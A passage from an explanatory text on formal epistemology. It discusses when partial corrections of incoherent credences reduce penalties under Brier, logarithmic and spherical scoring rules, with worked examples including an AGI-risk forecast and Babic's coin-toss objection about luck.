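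A small change to the credences can be safe under two rules, meaning that it lowers the penalty under both in every outcome, even if a complete correction isn't. Konek shows that, for a claim and its negation, such a change exists if the rules are similar enough in how they weight decisions with different thresholds. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and spherical scores, but those two are too different from each other. For credences of 0.9 and 0.2, no small change is safe under both the logarithmic and spherical scores.

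For the three-claim forecast, even the Brier and logarithmic scores have no safe move in common. Consider a small change that lowers AGI by α, raises catastrophe by γ and raises AGI without catastrophe by ν. The following conditions are necessary for the penalty to fall:

- logarithmic score, AGI but no catastrophe: α < 1.43ν − 0.53γ
- logarithmic score, neither: α > 0.77ν + 0.53γ
- Brier score, AGI and a catastrophe: α < 1.9γ − 0.7ν

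The first two conditions require γ to be less than about 0.63ν, while the last two require it to be more than about 1.07ν. All four can hold only if ν and γ are negative, but lowering the credence in catastrophe would increase the logarithmic penalty if AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows. Since both penalties are convex, a larger move can't be safe under both rules if no small move in the same direction is. So no forecast, coherent or incoherent, dominates hers under both rules.

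A partial correction can also move in the wrong direction. In Konek's coin example, moving halfway from 0.2 and 0.2 to the Brier correction gives 0.35 and 0.35, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.545. Moving halfway to the known chances gives 0.2 and 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.41. Konek reports that Staffel recommends moving directly towards the nearest coherent forecast only when the person has no information suggesting that one credence needs more revision than another. He also notes that she offers her theory as a way to evaluate incoherent people, not as general advice on how to change their minds.

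Boris Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, challenges the idea that being closer to coherence makes someone more rational. When an incoherent person updates on evidence by Bayes's rule, her credences can become more or less coherent depending on what she happens to observe, so the idea implies that how rational she is depends partly on luck.

For example, someone might believe that a coin has either an 80% chance of landing heads or an 80% chance of landing tails. She gives these hypotheses credences of 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%, and she gives heads on the next toss a credence of 50%. After the toss, she multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then divides by the 50% credence she had given that result.

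| Result | Heads-biased coin | Tails-biased coin | Excess over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Heads | 96% | 20% | 16 points |
| Tails | 24% | 80% | 4 points |

She reasons in the same way in both cases, but ends up four times as far from coherence if the coin lands heads.

This objection shows that the smaller gap left by a partial correction may not last after a person updates on new evidence. It is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees that a partial correction lowers the penalty of the credences she has now. A forecaster who corrects her credences completely before updating avoids the problem, because conditionalization keeps coherent credences coherent. A forecaster who has corrected them only partly should check for conflicts again after each new piece of evidence.
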